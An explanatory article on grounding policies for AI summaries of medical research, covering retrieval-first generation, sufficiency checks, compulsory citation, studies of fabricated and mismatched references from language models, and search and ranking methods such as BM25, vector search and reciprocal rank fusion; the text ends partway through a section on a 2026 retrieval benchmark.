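# Grounding Policies for AI Summaries of Medical Literature: Retrieval First, Evidence Checks and Compulsory Citation

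## What are grounding policies, and what counts as an unsupported claim?

A grounding policy is a set of rules that ties what an AI system writes to sources it has retrieved. Developers use these policies in systems that summarise medical research because a language model on its own can confidently report findings and cite papers that don't exist or are about something else. A full policy has three rules: search the literature before writing, answer only if the search finds enough evidence, and cite a source for every claim. A claim here is one checkable statement, usually a sentence or part of one. "Drug X cut hospital admissions by 20% and caused few side effects" contains two claims, and a source may support only one of them.

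### Language models and parametric memory

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. Training on an enormous body of writing adjusts a very large set of numbers, the model's parameters, until the predictions are good. Further training shapes the model to answer questions and follow instructions. Anything the model can then state about medicine without looking it up comes from its parameters, and researchers call this stored knowledge parametric memory.

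*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020), the paper that named retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), contrasts parametric memory, which is knowledge stored in a model's parameters, with a collection of documents that the system can search. People can't trace a parameter back to the clinical trial it came from, but they can read the documents and replace them with newer ones.

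Parametric memory also goes out of date. *Retrieval augmented generation for large language models in healthcare* (Amugongo, Mascheroni and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about the symptoms of a new COVID variant. A model whose training ended before the variant appeared has no information about it, but it may answer anyway. A model trained on many references can also produce a correctly formatted author, journal and year whether or not the paper exists.

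Researchers usually call such output hallucination. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, define medical hallucination broadly, as any misleading medical content that a model generates. They worry most about plausible errors. A wrong dose or a missed drug interaction can kill, and patients often lack the background to notice the error.

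### The steps of an evidence synthesis

Evidence synthesis means finding, selecting, appraising and summarising the studies that bear on a question. Medicine relies heavily on it because single studies can mislead. *Epistemic and ethical limits of large language models in evidence-based medicine* recounts that the physician Archibald Cochrane criticised his profession for lacking a regularly updated critical summary of all the relevant randomised trials. The organisation named after him now produces such summaries, called systematic reviews, and publishes the standard handbook on how to do them.

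*Starting a review*, the handbook's opening chapter (Lasserson, Thomas and Higgins, 2024), begins with the question. Reviewers usually specify a population, an intervention, a comparison and an outcome, for example adults with heart failure, drug X, a placebo, and hospital admissions. Before looking at the findings, they write a protocol that fixes which studies will count and how the team will analyse them, so that the findings cannot influence the method. They then try to find every eligible study. Cochrane's *Systematic Reviews* includes unpublished studies in that search, because whether a result is published can depend on what the result was.

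At least two people independently decide which studies qualify and extract the data from them. The team also assesses each study for bias, for instance by checking whether patients knew which treatment they were getting. If the data permit, a meta-analysis pools the results into one estimate. The reviewers then rate the certainty of the evidence, meaning how confident they can be in a finding given the quality and agreement of the studies. Finally, they write the summary.

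A grounding policy covers less than this list. It governs only the search and the link between a sentence and its source. The three rules do not require a protocol, a bias assessment or a rating of certainty, although a developer could add them.

### What a PubMed record contains

Most systems in this field search PubMed, the US index of biomedical papers. Every record has a PMID, which the National Library of Medicine describes as a number of one to eight digits that it never reuses, even after deleting a record. A program can therefore quickly check whether a record exists by looking up its PMID.

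Confirming that a PubMed ID exists establishes very little else. The digits encode nothing about the article's subject, and PubMed holds tens of millions of records, so an eight-digit number made up at random has a fair chance of belonging to a real paper.

The record gives the title, authors and journal, and usually an abstract, which is the authors' own summary of a few hundred words. PubMed does not hold the full text of articles, according to NCBI, the part of the Library that runs it. A sister archive, PubMed Central, has the full text of some articles, under a separate identifier that starts with "PMC". Older records often have no abstract, and for years the Library cut long abstracts off at 250 or 400 words.

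An abstract might give the 20% figure for drug X but leave out that it applies to one subgroup, so a claim can look supported until it is checked against the full text. Software can shorten the evidence further. The system for checking biomedical claims in Saglain's *Real PMIDs, Wrong Papers* (2026) gave the model only titles and abstracts, and cut each abstract at 1,500 characters. Abstracts tend to put their results and conclusions at the end, so a cut like this can remove them.

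### The three rules and the failures behind them

**Search first.** This rule is aimed at answers from parametric memory, with their stale facts and invented references. The system searches a collection of documents before it writes and gives the results to the model along with the question. *PubMed Reasoner* (2026) works this way: it gathers evidence from PubMed, groups the passages by article, condenses them into a summary that keeps each citation, and only then composes the answer. (How such searches work is a subject of its own.)

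A search may return little, or only papers near the topic that do not answer the question. A model that has to write something will then tend to fill the gap from memory, and the result looks grounded because a search took place. A **sufficiency check** is meant to catch this by testing whether the retrieved text contains enough to answer the question, though "enough" is hard to define. If the text falls short, the system searches again or abstains, which means that it declines to answer or states that the evidence is insufficient. *BioHarness*, a biomedical question-answering system, has the model draft an answer and compares the draft with the retrieved titles and abstracts; a poor match can lead to another search.

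**Compulsory citation** requires the model to cite a source for every claim. Even with good evidence, a model can add a claim that appears in none of the papers, and in an uncited paragraph readers can't tell which claim that is. Citations let a reader or a checking program compare each claim with the paper cited for it.

The rules depend on one another. A model that must cite sources but does not search for them may invent them. If it searches but does not have to cite, the reader cannot tell whether the search affected the text. *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) points out that retrieval alone does not guarantee that the evidence is relevant or that the claims and citations match it.

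### Rules in the prompt and rules in software

A developer can write any of these rules into the prompt, the text that the model receives with the question. Saglain's prompts, for example, include instructions to base the verdict on the retrieved abstracts and to "cite only PMIDs that appear in them". Models mostly follow such instructions. But an instruction only influences the model's predictions and does not block output that breaks the rule.

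Software can stop a summary from citing papers that the search did not return. Before the user sees the draft, a program checks every PMID against the search results and withholds the answer if any PMID is missing from them. Saglain's search agent uses code to enforce a different rule, which allows four searches and then requires a verdict, which can be "not enough info". The code did not enforce the citation rule, and Saglain counted the breaches afterwards.

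The two approaches combine easily. *Evidence-grounded decision support for cleantech innovation scouting* describes one such combination unusually clearly, though it comes from outside medicine. The prompt restricts which evidence identifiers the model may use, and the output format requires a field for them, so an answer that lacks them is malformed. A check at run time then confirms that the identifiers stay consistent from one stage to the next. If that check fails, or the evidence is insufficient, the system abstains and returns no citations.

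Simple matching can check only certain properties, though. A program can test whether a citation is present, whether the record exists and whether the search returned it. It can also check a quotation against its source. In *Show Your Work*, Windisch, Weyrich and colleagues (2026) required models to back each classification of a clinical trial with a word-for-word quote from the abstract. A match proves that the words are in the source, but not that they support the claim. Checking support requires a person or a verifier, which is a model or program that judges whether a source supports a claim, contradicts it or does not settle it. Developers can also make a verifier's approval compulsory, but unsupported claims will still get through if the verifier misjudges them.

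Strict enforcement lowers the answer rate, the share of questions that a system answers instead of abstaining, because it blocks some drafts. A system that always abstained would make no unsupported claims, but nobody would use it because it would never answer a question.

### One claim in five states

Suppose a summary for doctors who treat heart failure contains the sentence "Drug X cut hospital admissions by 20%." The drug and the papers below are imaginary.

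| State of the claim | What a reader finds on following it up |
|---|---|
| No citation | Nothing to open |
| Fabricated reference | Authors, title, journal and year in proper form, but no such paper |
| Unsupporting citation | A real paper on how the body absorbs drug X, with no data on admissions |
| Partial support | A real trial in which admissions fell by 20%, but only among patients over 75 |
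| Full support | A real trial in heart failure patients, with 20% fewer admissions on drug X than on placebo |

A fabricated reference is easier to catch than a real one that doesn't support the claim, because a lookup exposes the first, but someone has to read the paper to catch the second. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a test for AI agents that audit patient records, scores the agents' citations of medical policies in two steps. It first checks whether a citation resolves, meaning that the named document and lines exist. If the citation resolves, it then checks whether the passage supports the particular claim, and a passage that is only on a related topic fails. The two errors can overlap in practice. An invented title may come with a PMID that belongs to a real, unrelated article, so a program that looks up only the number will pass it.

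Some citations that don't support a claim are also more harmful than others. The paper on absorption is useless to the reader. A paper reporting that admissions rose on drug X would be worse, because evidence against the claim would be cited as support for it.

Most disagreements are probably about claims that the source only partly supports. The trial may cover a narrower population than the claim does, as in the table, or a different outcome, such as admissions for heart failure alone. The number can also be misread. If admissions fell from 10 per 100 patients to 8, the relative fall is 20% and the absolute fall is 2 percentage points. A reader who takes "20%" for the absolute figure will greatly overestimate the drug's benefit.

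*GroundWork* (2026), which presents a tool for examining scientific arguments, describes such a case. A researcher claims that a redesigned therapy improves outcomes in patients. The tool gathers sixteen pieces of evidence for the claim and four against. When she sorts them by source, she finds that nearly all the support comes from animals, and that the single item from a trial explains the reasons for the drug's design but reports no outcome. She narrows the claim to mice, and the evidence then supports it. A sentence in an AI summary can be narrowed in the same way, for example to patients over 75 if the source covers only them.

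Evaluators turn these states into scores. *Generative LLMs for educational recommendation*, an education paper, distinguishes measures that software can compute from those that require judgment. Software calculates the share of points that carry any citation and the share whose citations all belong to the supplied evidence. Judges then give each point 2 for full support, 1 for partial support (the general idea holds but key details are missing) or 0 for none, halve the scores and average them. A four-sentence summary with valid citations throughout and support scores of 2, 2, 1 and 0 would get 100% on both software measures, but (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0) / 4 = 0.625 for support. In medicine, even that average may overstate the summary's quality if the sentence that scored 0 was the one about dosage.

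Two other measures recur in the literature. The citation support rate is the share of citations whose source supports the claim. Citation coverage, in the strict sense, is the share of sentences with at least one supporting citation, so a sentence with only a fabricated reference counts as uncovered. Both measures vary widely between systems.

### Support and truth

None of the five states settles whether drug X works. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) gives the clearest definition of support. A source passage *P* supports a statement *s* if an ordinary reader would agree that "According to *P*, *s*" is correct. Some inference is allowed. For example, a text that gives George Harrison's date of birth and the release date of his first solo album supports the statement that he was 25 when it came out. The statement must also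 make sense by itself, so "It cut admissions by 20%" can't be tested until someone specifies what "it" was, in which patients, and compared with what.

Rashkin and colleagues deliberately avoid judging whether statements are factual. They assume that the source is a suitable reference and leave its quality to other measures. A claim can therefore be true but unsupported, as when Drug X does cut admissions by 20% but the summary cites nothing, or cites the absorption paper. It can also be false despite having full support, if the summary matches its source exactly but the trial was fraudulent, badly run or produced its result by chance.

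A missing source is not evidence against a claim. Under the criteria for judging medical answers in the *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* (2026), a source's failure to mention something does not show that it is false, and rejecting the evidence for a statement does not establish the opposite. *FindLink* (2026), a system for assessing proposed scientific connections, likewise labels a statement "refuted" only when there is explicit counterevidence, and otherwise "not established". Under its instructions, a hypothesis that authors propose in a paper supports only the claim that they proposed it, and the same evidence repeated in several places does not count as independent confirmation.

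A grounding policy's three rules are not enough to deal with sources that turn out to be wrong, but PubMed can help. When a journal retracts an article, the National Library of Medicine links the article's PubMed record to the retraction notice, and software can read that link. But a system that passes only the title and abstract to the model can lose the link, and the summary will then cite the retracted article as if it were still valid.

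## What happens when a model must cite but cannot search?

A model that must cite but cannot search has to write its references from what it learned in training, and early chatbots did this badly. Chelli (2024) gave three of them the inclusion criteria of 11 systematic reviews on shoulder problems and asked for papers that met the criteria. GPT-3.5 hallucinated 39.6% of its references, GPT-4 28.6%, and Bard (now Gemini) 91.4%.

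### Filling in one missing reference

In September 2026, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues published a much larger test, *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*. They took 69 passages from published papers in ten biomedical fields and replaced one reference in each with a placeholder. They then asked 26 models from eight developers to supply the missing reference in full, with its title, authors, journal, year and either a PMID or a DOI (digital object identifier, a code that links permanently to a publication). The models dated from March 2023 to May 2026, and none had web search.

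In 50 of the passages, the reference that the team removed was fabricated. The team had found these fabrications in an earlier audit of published papers, which identified at least one fabricated reference in one in 277 papers from early 2026, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*. The other 19 passages had carried real references and served as controls. Topaz and colleagues wanted to know whether the same context would produce a fabrication again. It often did, but the new titles bore little resemblance to the published fakes, so the models were mostly making up new references instead of repeating ones already in the literature.

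To classify the responses, a program searched for every title in PubMed and three other indexes, and people reviewed the close matches by hand.

| Class | What the model supplied | Share of 24,518 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiable | The title of a real paper, with at least one identifier that leads to it | 30.9% |
| Partial match | The title of a real paper, but no identifier that leads to it | 12.0% |
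| Fabricated | A title that matches no paper in the four indexes | 55.4% |
| Declined | No reference | 1.7% |

A verifiable reference can lead to a real paper and still misstate who wrote it, so Topaz and colleagues also counted the verifiable references whose journal, year and listed authors were all correct. Only 14.9% of all responses met this stricter standard.

These averages pool very different models. Ministral 3B, a small model from the French company Mistral, did worst. It fabricated 98.4% of its references and never produced a verifiable one. The five models released in 2026 (Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Mistral Small) did better as a group, with 35.3% fabricated and 31.8% correct in every field. Mistral Small fabricated 71.4%, while the pooled rate for the other four was about 24%. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best result in the test, but only 54.6% of its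 responses were correct in every field, compared with 48.1% for GPT-5.5.

Among tested models from the same developer, the smallest produced the fewest verifiable references. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, reached 13.1%, while the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 34.6%. A developer who picks a small model to save money should probably expect more fabrication. Models also differ widely outside medicine. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) audited 69,557 citations from ten commercial models in four academic fields and found a fivefold range in fabrication rates.

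The test is harsh because it would count a real paper as fabricated if none of the four indexes listed it or if the model had heavily reworded its title. It is also very lenient about relevance. Topaz and colleagues did not check whether the paper supported the passage, so a real paper on any subject would pass. The 14.9% is therefore best read as an upper limit on the share of good citations in this test, since some of the correctly described papers were presumably about something else.

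### Real papers with invented co-authors

When a model cited a real paper, it usually got the journal and the year right (97.1% and 95.8% of verifiable references). The author list was correct in only 51.7% of the references that named individual authors. Typically the first author was right and the model had invented the others. The scoring doesn't explain these errors, since a model could write "et al." after the first name and still get the point.

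One possible reason is that papers often cite each other by first author alone, so that name appears near the topic in a model's training text far more often than the other authors' names. Naming the authors correctly is also partly separate from finding the paper. Claude Opus 4.6 and the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced almost the same share of verifiable references, 77.6% and 76.6%, but Opus named the authors correctly in 78.7% of those references and Sonnet in 28.7%.

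An invented co-author is a fairly mild error for someone deciding whether to prescribe a drug, because the title still leads to the paper. Some partial matches are worse. One model gave the exact title of a study on fat tissue and cardiovascular disease with the PMID of an orthodontics paper. Another paired a real immunotherapy title with the identifier of an economics article. Anyone who follows such an identifier lands on the wrong article and may well conclude that the right one doesn't exist.

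### How refusals change a fabrication rate

Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate of the 26 models, at 10.2% of all responses, but it declined to give a reference 52.1% of the time. It gave one in the remaining 47.9% of responses, so 21.3% of its references were fabricated (10.2 / 47.9).

The same division for some other models in the test gives a rather different ranking:

| Model | Declined | Fabricated, of all responses | Fabricated, of references given |
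|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 52.1% | 10.2% | 21.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.6% | 13.0% | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.2% | 14.5% | 14.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.3% | 18.5% | 18.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.9% | 32.7% | 38.4% |

Both rates are legitimate. A journal editor needs the first to estimate how many fake references will turn up in a batch of manuscripts, and a doctor needs the second to judge how likely a particular reference is to be real. Opus 4.8 did worse than three of the models in the table on the second rate.

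Ideally, a model would decline when it was about to invent something and answer when it knew the paper. There is no sign that Opus 4.8 did this, since the references it did give were no more accurate than those of Opus 4.6, which almost never declined. This is only weak evidence, because the two models may differ in other ways and Opus 4.8 supplied just 382 responses.

When a model without a search tool doesn't know a paper, declining to cite it is still better than inventing a reference. Opus 4.8 and Haiku 4.5 both stated that they could not supply reliable bibliographic information, which is about the most useful response a model can give in that situation. But developers can't rely on models to decline on their own, because the other 24 models did so in fewer than 3% of responses. Abstention that a developer deliberately builds into a system is a separate case. A strict citation rule could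 even work against refusals if the software treats an answer without a reference as malformed and asks again.

There is a little evidence that stricter citation requirements push models towards inventing references. Davis and Mahmoud (2026), in *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, generated 36 academic-style documents with four systems, including Gemini 3 and ChatGPT 5.1. Stricter requirements were associated with more invalid or inconsistent references. Without any, the usual problem was unsupported claims. The sample was small and the documents were not medical, but the pattern makes sense because a citation requirement changes the form of the error without giving the model any more information.

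### Seven ways to ask for a citation

The 26-model test does not show whether the real papers supported the claims they were cited for. Jin, Fang and colleagues (2026) examined this directly in *Med-V1*, though with older models. They gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 the same 40 medical questions and varied only the citation instruction, which had seven versions. Five asked for a standard reference style (NLM, AMA, Vancouver, APA or MLA), one for a bare PMID and one for a bare DOI. The paper describes no search tool for either model.

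GPT-5 then split each answer into claims, each paired with its citation, and software tried to match every citation to a PubMed record. For each match, Med-V1, a small verifier the team had trained, used the title and abstract to score the paper's support for the claim from −2 (strong contradiction) to +2 (strong agreement). A score of +1 or +2 counted as support, so partial support was enough.

| Instruction | Citations that matched a PubMed record (both models) | Matched citations without support, GPT-4o | Matched citations without support, GPT-5 |
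|---|---|---|---|
| Five reference styles | 44.6–83.3% | 42.8–55.8% | 44.9–53.0% |
| DOI only | Fewer than half | Over 80% | 47.5% |
| PMID only | 100% | 96.3% | 85.7% |

In the last row, both models were asked for PMIDs. All the numbers they gave belonged to real records, but almost none of those records had anything to do with the claim. For instance, GPT-5 supported a statement about emollients (skin moisturisers) with the PMID of an article on laparoscopic imaging.

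PMIDs do much worse than ordinary references because they contain no words, so one wrong digit leads to an unrelated paper. A Vancouver-style reference is mostly words, and words about sleep apnoea tend to lead to a paper on sleep apnoea even if the model has misremembered a detail. The matching software also helped these references, since it kept the top-ranked record it found. DOIs fall somewhere in between. Jin and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 had memorised more DOIs than GPT-4o had.

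Combining the two columns gives the share of all citations that supported the claim. When GPT-5 gave citations as PMIDs, all of them matched a record, but only about 14 in 100 supported the claim. In NLM, AMA or Vancouver style, 61.4% to 83.3% matched a record, and an estimated 29 to 46 in 100 supported the claim. Asking for PMIDs therefore produced half as many useful citations, or fewer.

Med-V1 agreed with the human labels about 75% of the time on the collection that supplied the 40 questions, and it may have missed support in the full text because it checked only abstracts. The exact percentages are therefore somewhat uncertain. But Med-V1 evaluated all seven formats, and its errors can hardly explain a jump from around 50% to 86% for the same model answering the same questions.

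Longer answers did not solve the problem either. Human experts made an average of 10.3 claims per answer. GPT-5 averaged between 18.6 and 36.3, depending on the format, but no format averaged more than 8.3 supported claims. GPT-4o's highest average was 3.2 supported claims. GPT-5's answers contained far more citations than the experts' answers, but most were useless as evidence.

### What an identifier check lets through

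A model can satisfy the rule "every claim must carry a PMID, and every PMID must exist" without consulting any source, even if software enforces the rule. In the test by Jin and colleagues, all of GPT-4o's PMIDs would have passed the existence check, but 96.3% of them did not support the claim.

It could also mislead a developer. Someone who measured only how many citations resolve would see failures of 17% or more with the standard styles and none with bare PMIDs. Switching to PMIDs would then appear to eliminate fabricated references, but it would actually replace errors that this measure detects with errors that it misses.

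A better version of the rule requires the title as well as the number. A program can then compare the title with the record, which is how Topaz and colleagues caught the orthodontics paper. This removes mismatched identifiers, but it doesn't catch a real paper that the model describes correctly but that doesn't support the claim. The stronger check, rejecting any PMID that the search did not return, is impossible here because there was no search.

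In the second half of 2025, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026, *Errors in AI-Assisted Retrieval of Medical Literature*) asked the free versions of five chatbots to check their own references. They pasted in the abstracts of 40 articles from leading medical journals, one at a time, and asked each chatbot for ten related references, 2,000 in all. They then told it to confirm the DOI, the PMID and the Google Scholar link. After that step, 47.8% of the references had no valid identifier, had no valid link and did not appear in the original article's reference list. The rate of such complete failures ranged from 11.2% for Grok to 78.5% for Gemini. Gao and colleagues conclude that the request to confirm did not appear to help. That is plausible, but every reference went through the same step, so the study has no unchecked references for comparison.

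### The same task with search switched on

Gao and colleagues do not report which of the five chatbots searched the web, so the 47.8% can't be taken as a figure for models without search. They also list the model behind DeepSeek as "GPT-4", which is an OpenAI model, so it isn't fully clear what they tested. Perplexity normally searches before it answers, yet only 35 of its 400 references had a valid PMID. The study is decent evidence that people who used free chatbots in 2025 got bad references, but we can't tell from it how much of the problem came from a lack of search.

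Pastucha, Skarżyński and colleagues (2026), in *Reference Accuracy in Large Language Model Chatbots*, tested ChatGPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without web search, asking for references on 25 topics in ear, nose and throat medicine. The two versions with search were more accurate than all the versions without it, but even with search, ChatGPT-4.1 got only 51% of its references right and Gemini 41%. Common errors across the chatbots included wrong author names and wrong DOIs. Some DOIs were wrong only in the last digit but pointed to a different paper.

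Newer systems with search do far better. In July 2026, Liu, Jin and colleagues asked ChatGPT with GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all with web search, for clinical studies on the topics of 20 Cochrane reviews (*Do AI chatbots find what experts would?*, 2026). Of the 7,676 citations that matched a real study, 3.0% contained a bibliographic error. Only 23 other citations led to no real publication, all of them from Claude.

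Both 2026 tests included GPT-5.5. Without search, it fabricated 14.5% of its responses in the test by Topaz and colleagues, but it fabricated none of the citations that Liu and colleagues checked. Liu and colleagues set an easier task, because the chatbot could choose which studies to list and how to describe them, whereas Topaz and colleagues required a full reference for one particular gap in a text. That probably explains part of the difference, but search likely explains most of it.

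## How does retrieval-first generation work?

A retrieval-first system turns the user's question into one or more searches, ranks the passages it finds and copies the top-ranked ones into the prompt. Later steps can rarely correct an early mistake, because a passage that the search missed never reaches the model.

### From a clinical question to a query

A doctor might ask, "Does dapagliflozin keep people with heart failure out of hospital?" Few abstracts use that wording, and PubMed joins the words of a query with AND by default, so a long conversational question may match nothing.

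Many systems therefore have a language model rewrite the question as a Boolean query, which links terms with AND and OR. *ReviewPilot* (2026), a system for screening studies, builds one group of terms for each required concept. It joins the synonyms within a group with OR and the groups with AND. For the doctor's question, this might give:

(dapagliflozin OR "SGLT2 inhibitor") AND ("heart failure" OR "cardiac failure") AND (hospitalization OR admission)

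Adding a synonym widens the search, while adding another group narrows it. *PubMed Reasoner* also tests its query before relying on it. The model proposes terms from MeSH (Medical Subject Headings), the fixed vocabulary that indexes PubMed articles, and runs a trial search. It uses the returned titles and abstracts to judge whether each term captures its concept, finds articles on the question and contributes anything beyond the other terms. It then revises the query and tries again, while a simple program repairs misplaced operators and brackets.

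The wording of a search query strongly affects which papers are retrieved. When Saglain sent biomedical claims to PubMed almost as written, the top five results included a paper that experts had chosen as evidence only 6% of the time. When the models wrote their own queries, such as "chenodeoxycholic acid energy expenditure", the rate rose to 19–20%. That is still low, although papers the experts hadn't chosen could also have settled some of the claims.

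Model-written queries can do much better when the target is a whole systematic review. *Chained Prompting for Better Systematic Review Search Strategies* (2026) reports an average recall (the share of target articles that a search finds) of 0.87 over 81 reviews. The queries found every target article for 62 reviews and none for three. But the test left out reviews whose searches returned more than 1,000 records, so it probably favoured narrower topics.

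### Keyword search with BM25

A Boolean query only separates the records that match from those that don't. A system that can pass ten or twenty passages to the model also has to rank them, and the standard keyword formula for this is BM25. For a query *Q* and a passage *D*, it adds up a score for each query term *t*:

BM25(*D*, *Q*) = Σ IDF(*t*) × *f* × (*k*₁ + 1) / (*f* + *k*₁ × (1 − *b* + *b* × |*D*| / *L*))

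Here *f* is the number of times the term occurs in the passage, |*D*| is the length of the passage and *L* is the average length of all passages. The other parts work as follows:

- **IDF**, or inverse document frequency, gives rare terms more weight. If *n* of the *N* passages contain the term, a common version is ln(1 + (*N* − *n* + 0.5) / (*n* + 0.5)). In a collection of a million passages, a drug name found in 1,000 of them gets a weight of 6.9. A word found in half of them, as "patients" might be, gets 0.7.
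- ***k*₁** limits the effect of repetition. At a typical setting of 1.2, one occurrence in a passage of average length multiplies the weight by 1, two multiply it by 1.38 and ten by 1.96. No number of occurrences can push the multiplier past 2.2.
- ***b*** corrects for length, because long passages contain more words of every kind. At a typical setting of 0.75, a single occurrence in a passage of twice the average length counts for 0.71 instead of 1.

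BM25 is good at matching exact strings such as drug names and gene identifiers. It doesn't account for meaning, so in a search for "heart failure", a passage on "cardiac failure" matches only on the word "failure".

### Search by vector similarity

Vector search is meant to match synonyms that share no words, such as "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction". An embedding model converts each passage into a vector, a list of several hundred or more numbers, and is trained to give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. The system embeds the passages in advance and the query when it arrives. It then ranks the passages by the cosine of the angle between the query vector *q* and each passage vector *d*, *q* · *d* / (|*q*| × |*d*|), which is 1 when the two vectors point the same way.

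In *MetaSyn*, Xie, Su and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of search on a collection of 140,585 PubMed articles. For each of 86 published meta-analyses, they measured what share of the included studies in the collection appeared in the top 100 results. BM25 found 64.6%, a general embedding model 77.8%, and an embedding model they had trained on other meta-analyses 84.2%. The trained model found 91.7% in the top 200, but only about 17 of those 200 articles were included studies. Most of the rest were on a related topic but had the wrong patients, comparison or study design. Searching by similarity of meaning does little to detect these mismatches.

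Comparing a query with millions of vectors is slow. *A Systematic Study of Biomedical Retrieval Pipeline Trade-offs in Performance and Efficiency* (Stepanyan and McDermott, 2026) reports that an exhaustive search of its combined biomedical collections handled less than one query per second. An index that follows links between neighbouring vectors handled about 50 per second, but its results were somewhat worse because it can miss close matches.

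### Merging two ranked lists

Many systems run both searches and merge the results. Adding the scores makes little sense, because BM25 scores have no fixed upper limit and a cosine never exceeds 1. Reciprocal rank fusion uses only each paper's position in the lists:

score = Σ 1 / (60 + rank)

| Paper | Keyword rank | Vector rank | Sum | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 10 | 1/61 + 1/70 | 0.0307 |
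| B | 3 | 4 | 1/63 + 1/64 | 0.0315 |

Paper B ranks first overall, although neither search put it first. This happens because the constant 60 makes the gap in score between 1st and 10th place small. Without the constant, paper A would score 1.1 and paper B 0.58.

The method sometimes favours papers that appear on both lists too strongly. A paper ranked first on one list and missing from the other scores 0.0164, less than the 0.0182 for a paper ranked 50th on both. The one paper on a rare gene could therefore end up far down the combined list if only the keyword search matched the gene's name.

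In *Beyond text*, Venkatesh, Sudhakaran and Om Kumar (2026) tested retrieval on 1.1 million passages, mostly from full papers in PubMed Central. They used 290 questions from BioASQ, a long-running challenge in which experts write biomedical questions and model answers. Vector search alone placed 69.3% of the relevant documents in the top ten, and combining it with BM25 raised this to 73.2%.

### Reranking the shortlist

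An embedding model encodes a passage as a vector before anyone asks a question, so the vector can't favour the details a particular question depends on. A cross-encoder processes the question and the passage together and gives the pair a single relevance score. Scoring a million passages this way is too slow, so systems apply the cross-encoder to a shortlist, and it can only reorder what the earlier searches found.

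Venkatesh and colleagues reranked the top 100 merged passages and discarded those that the cross-encoder scored as irrelevant. They also applied maximal marginal relevance (MMR), which picks passages one at a time and penalises any that resemble those already chosen:

MMR = λ × relevance − (1 − λ) × greatest similarity to a chosen passage

With λ at 0.6, this keeps near-duplicates from filling the prompt. Together, the two steps raised the share of relevant documents in the top ten to 79.9%. Median search time grew from 36 milliseconds for vector search alone to about 900 milliseconds, which hardly matters when the whole answer takes 15 seconds or more.

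### Cutting papers into passages

Developers have to split full papers into passages before running any of these searches. A single vector for a whole paper blurs its findings together, and a few whole papers can fill a prompt. Developers usually measure passages in tokens, the pieces of text a model processes, which average about three-quarters of an English word.

A short passage might contain "admissions fell by 20%" but omit the earlier sentence that limits the trial to patients over 75, while a longer passage keeps that sentence but adds irrelevant text. Stepanyan and McDermott compared passages of 64 to 2,048 tokens, using a language model to judge which were more helpful. Length made almost no difference when averaged over all queries. However, results were best at 128 tokens for exam-style questions and kept improving up to 2,048 tokens for scientific queries. Evidence synthesis is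 closer to the scientific queries, so longer passages are probably the better default there.

*Pursuing Best Industrial Practices for Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Medical Domain* (2026) describes two ways to reduce the context lost when documents are split into passages. Passages can overlap, or the system can search short passages and give the model the longer passage around each match. Venkatesh and colleagues tried something similar to the second method, expanding each match to as much as 2,500 characters of its section. The answers then shared less wording with the experts' answers. But the model also received four sections instead of eight passages, so the decline may have been due to having fewer sources.

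### Building the prompt

In the last step before writing, the system puts the instructions, the question and the chosen passages into one prompt, usually numbering each passage so that the model can cite it. *Dal@TREC25*, by Arora, Jaiswal and colleagues, describes a pipeline that discards most of the retrieved text before reaching this step. BM25 returns 5,000 documents. A language model also splits the question into five narrower ones, and a vector search returns 1,000 documents for each. The pipeline fuses these results, then a reranker scores the top 1,000, keeps ten abstracts and extracts 30 sentences from them.

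The model that writes the answer sees those 30 sentences and nothing else from up to 10,000 documents. A sentence on who took part in a trial can easily fall out at the last cut, even when the search found the right trial. (Some systems write first and look for supporting papers afterwards, in which case the search supplies citations but doesn't inform the draft.)

### One search or several

In the pipeline described so far, the system searches once and then writes. An agent can read the results, notice what is missing and search again. Arora and colleagues built a version in which the model judged whether its 30 sentences were enough and, if not, wrote a new query for the missing information. After more than five rounds, the software forced an answer. (When to stop is a problem in its own right.)

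Repeated search should help when the first results contain something the question left out, such as a drug's older name. In practice, agents may not search much. Saglain allowed four searches per claim, but the two models averaged 1.4 and 1.7. Most of the improvement over a single literal search therefore probably came from wording the queries better, not from searching again.

Xie and colleagues found that a single large search covered a whole field better than research agents did. They gave GPT-5.4 the top 200 titles and abstracts at once and asked for a report, which listed an average of 48.4% of the studies included in the reviews. Two research agents with the same model and search tool listed 30.3% and 27.2%. The agents' searches kept returning the same papers, so they saw an average of only 47 and 36 different articles, which made the comparison uneven. In 12 reviews examined more closely,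 one agent's 13 searches returned 260 results but only about 48 different articles. On those reviews, the agent listed about the same share of studies as the single search (36.0% against 36.5%) but used more than twice as many tokens.

Xie and colleagues then altered the search to return the included studies first. The better agent's score rose from 30.3% to 48.8%, so poor search results had been lowering it. The single-search system's score hardly changed, from 48.4% to 48.6%. That system left out half of the studies even when all of them were in its prompt, so improving the search could not fix the omissions.

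The case for repeated search is stronger for narrow questions than for broad syntheses. On a standard medical test, *PubMed Reasoner* beat a system that used a single unrefined query. For a broad synthesis, repeated search seems worthwhile only if each new query finds papers that the earlier ones missed.

### The May 2026 comparison of search strategies

In *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Bal and Puhan (2026) compared five retrieval strategies while keeping everything else fixed. They split 40,181 PubMed passages into 45,491 chunks of up to 512 tokens and drew 250 questions at random from a BioASQ set. Each strategy supplied ten chunks per question to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from July 2024.

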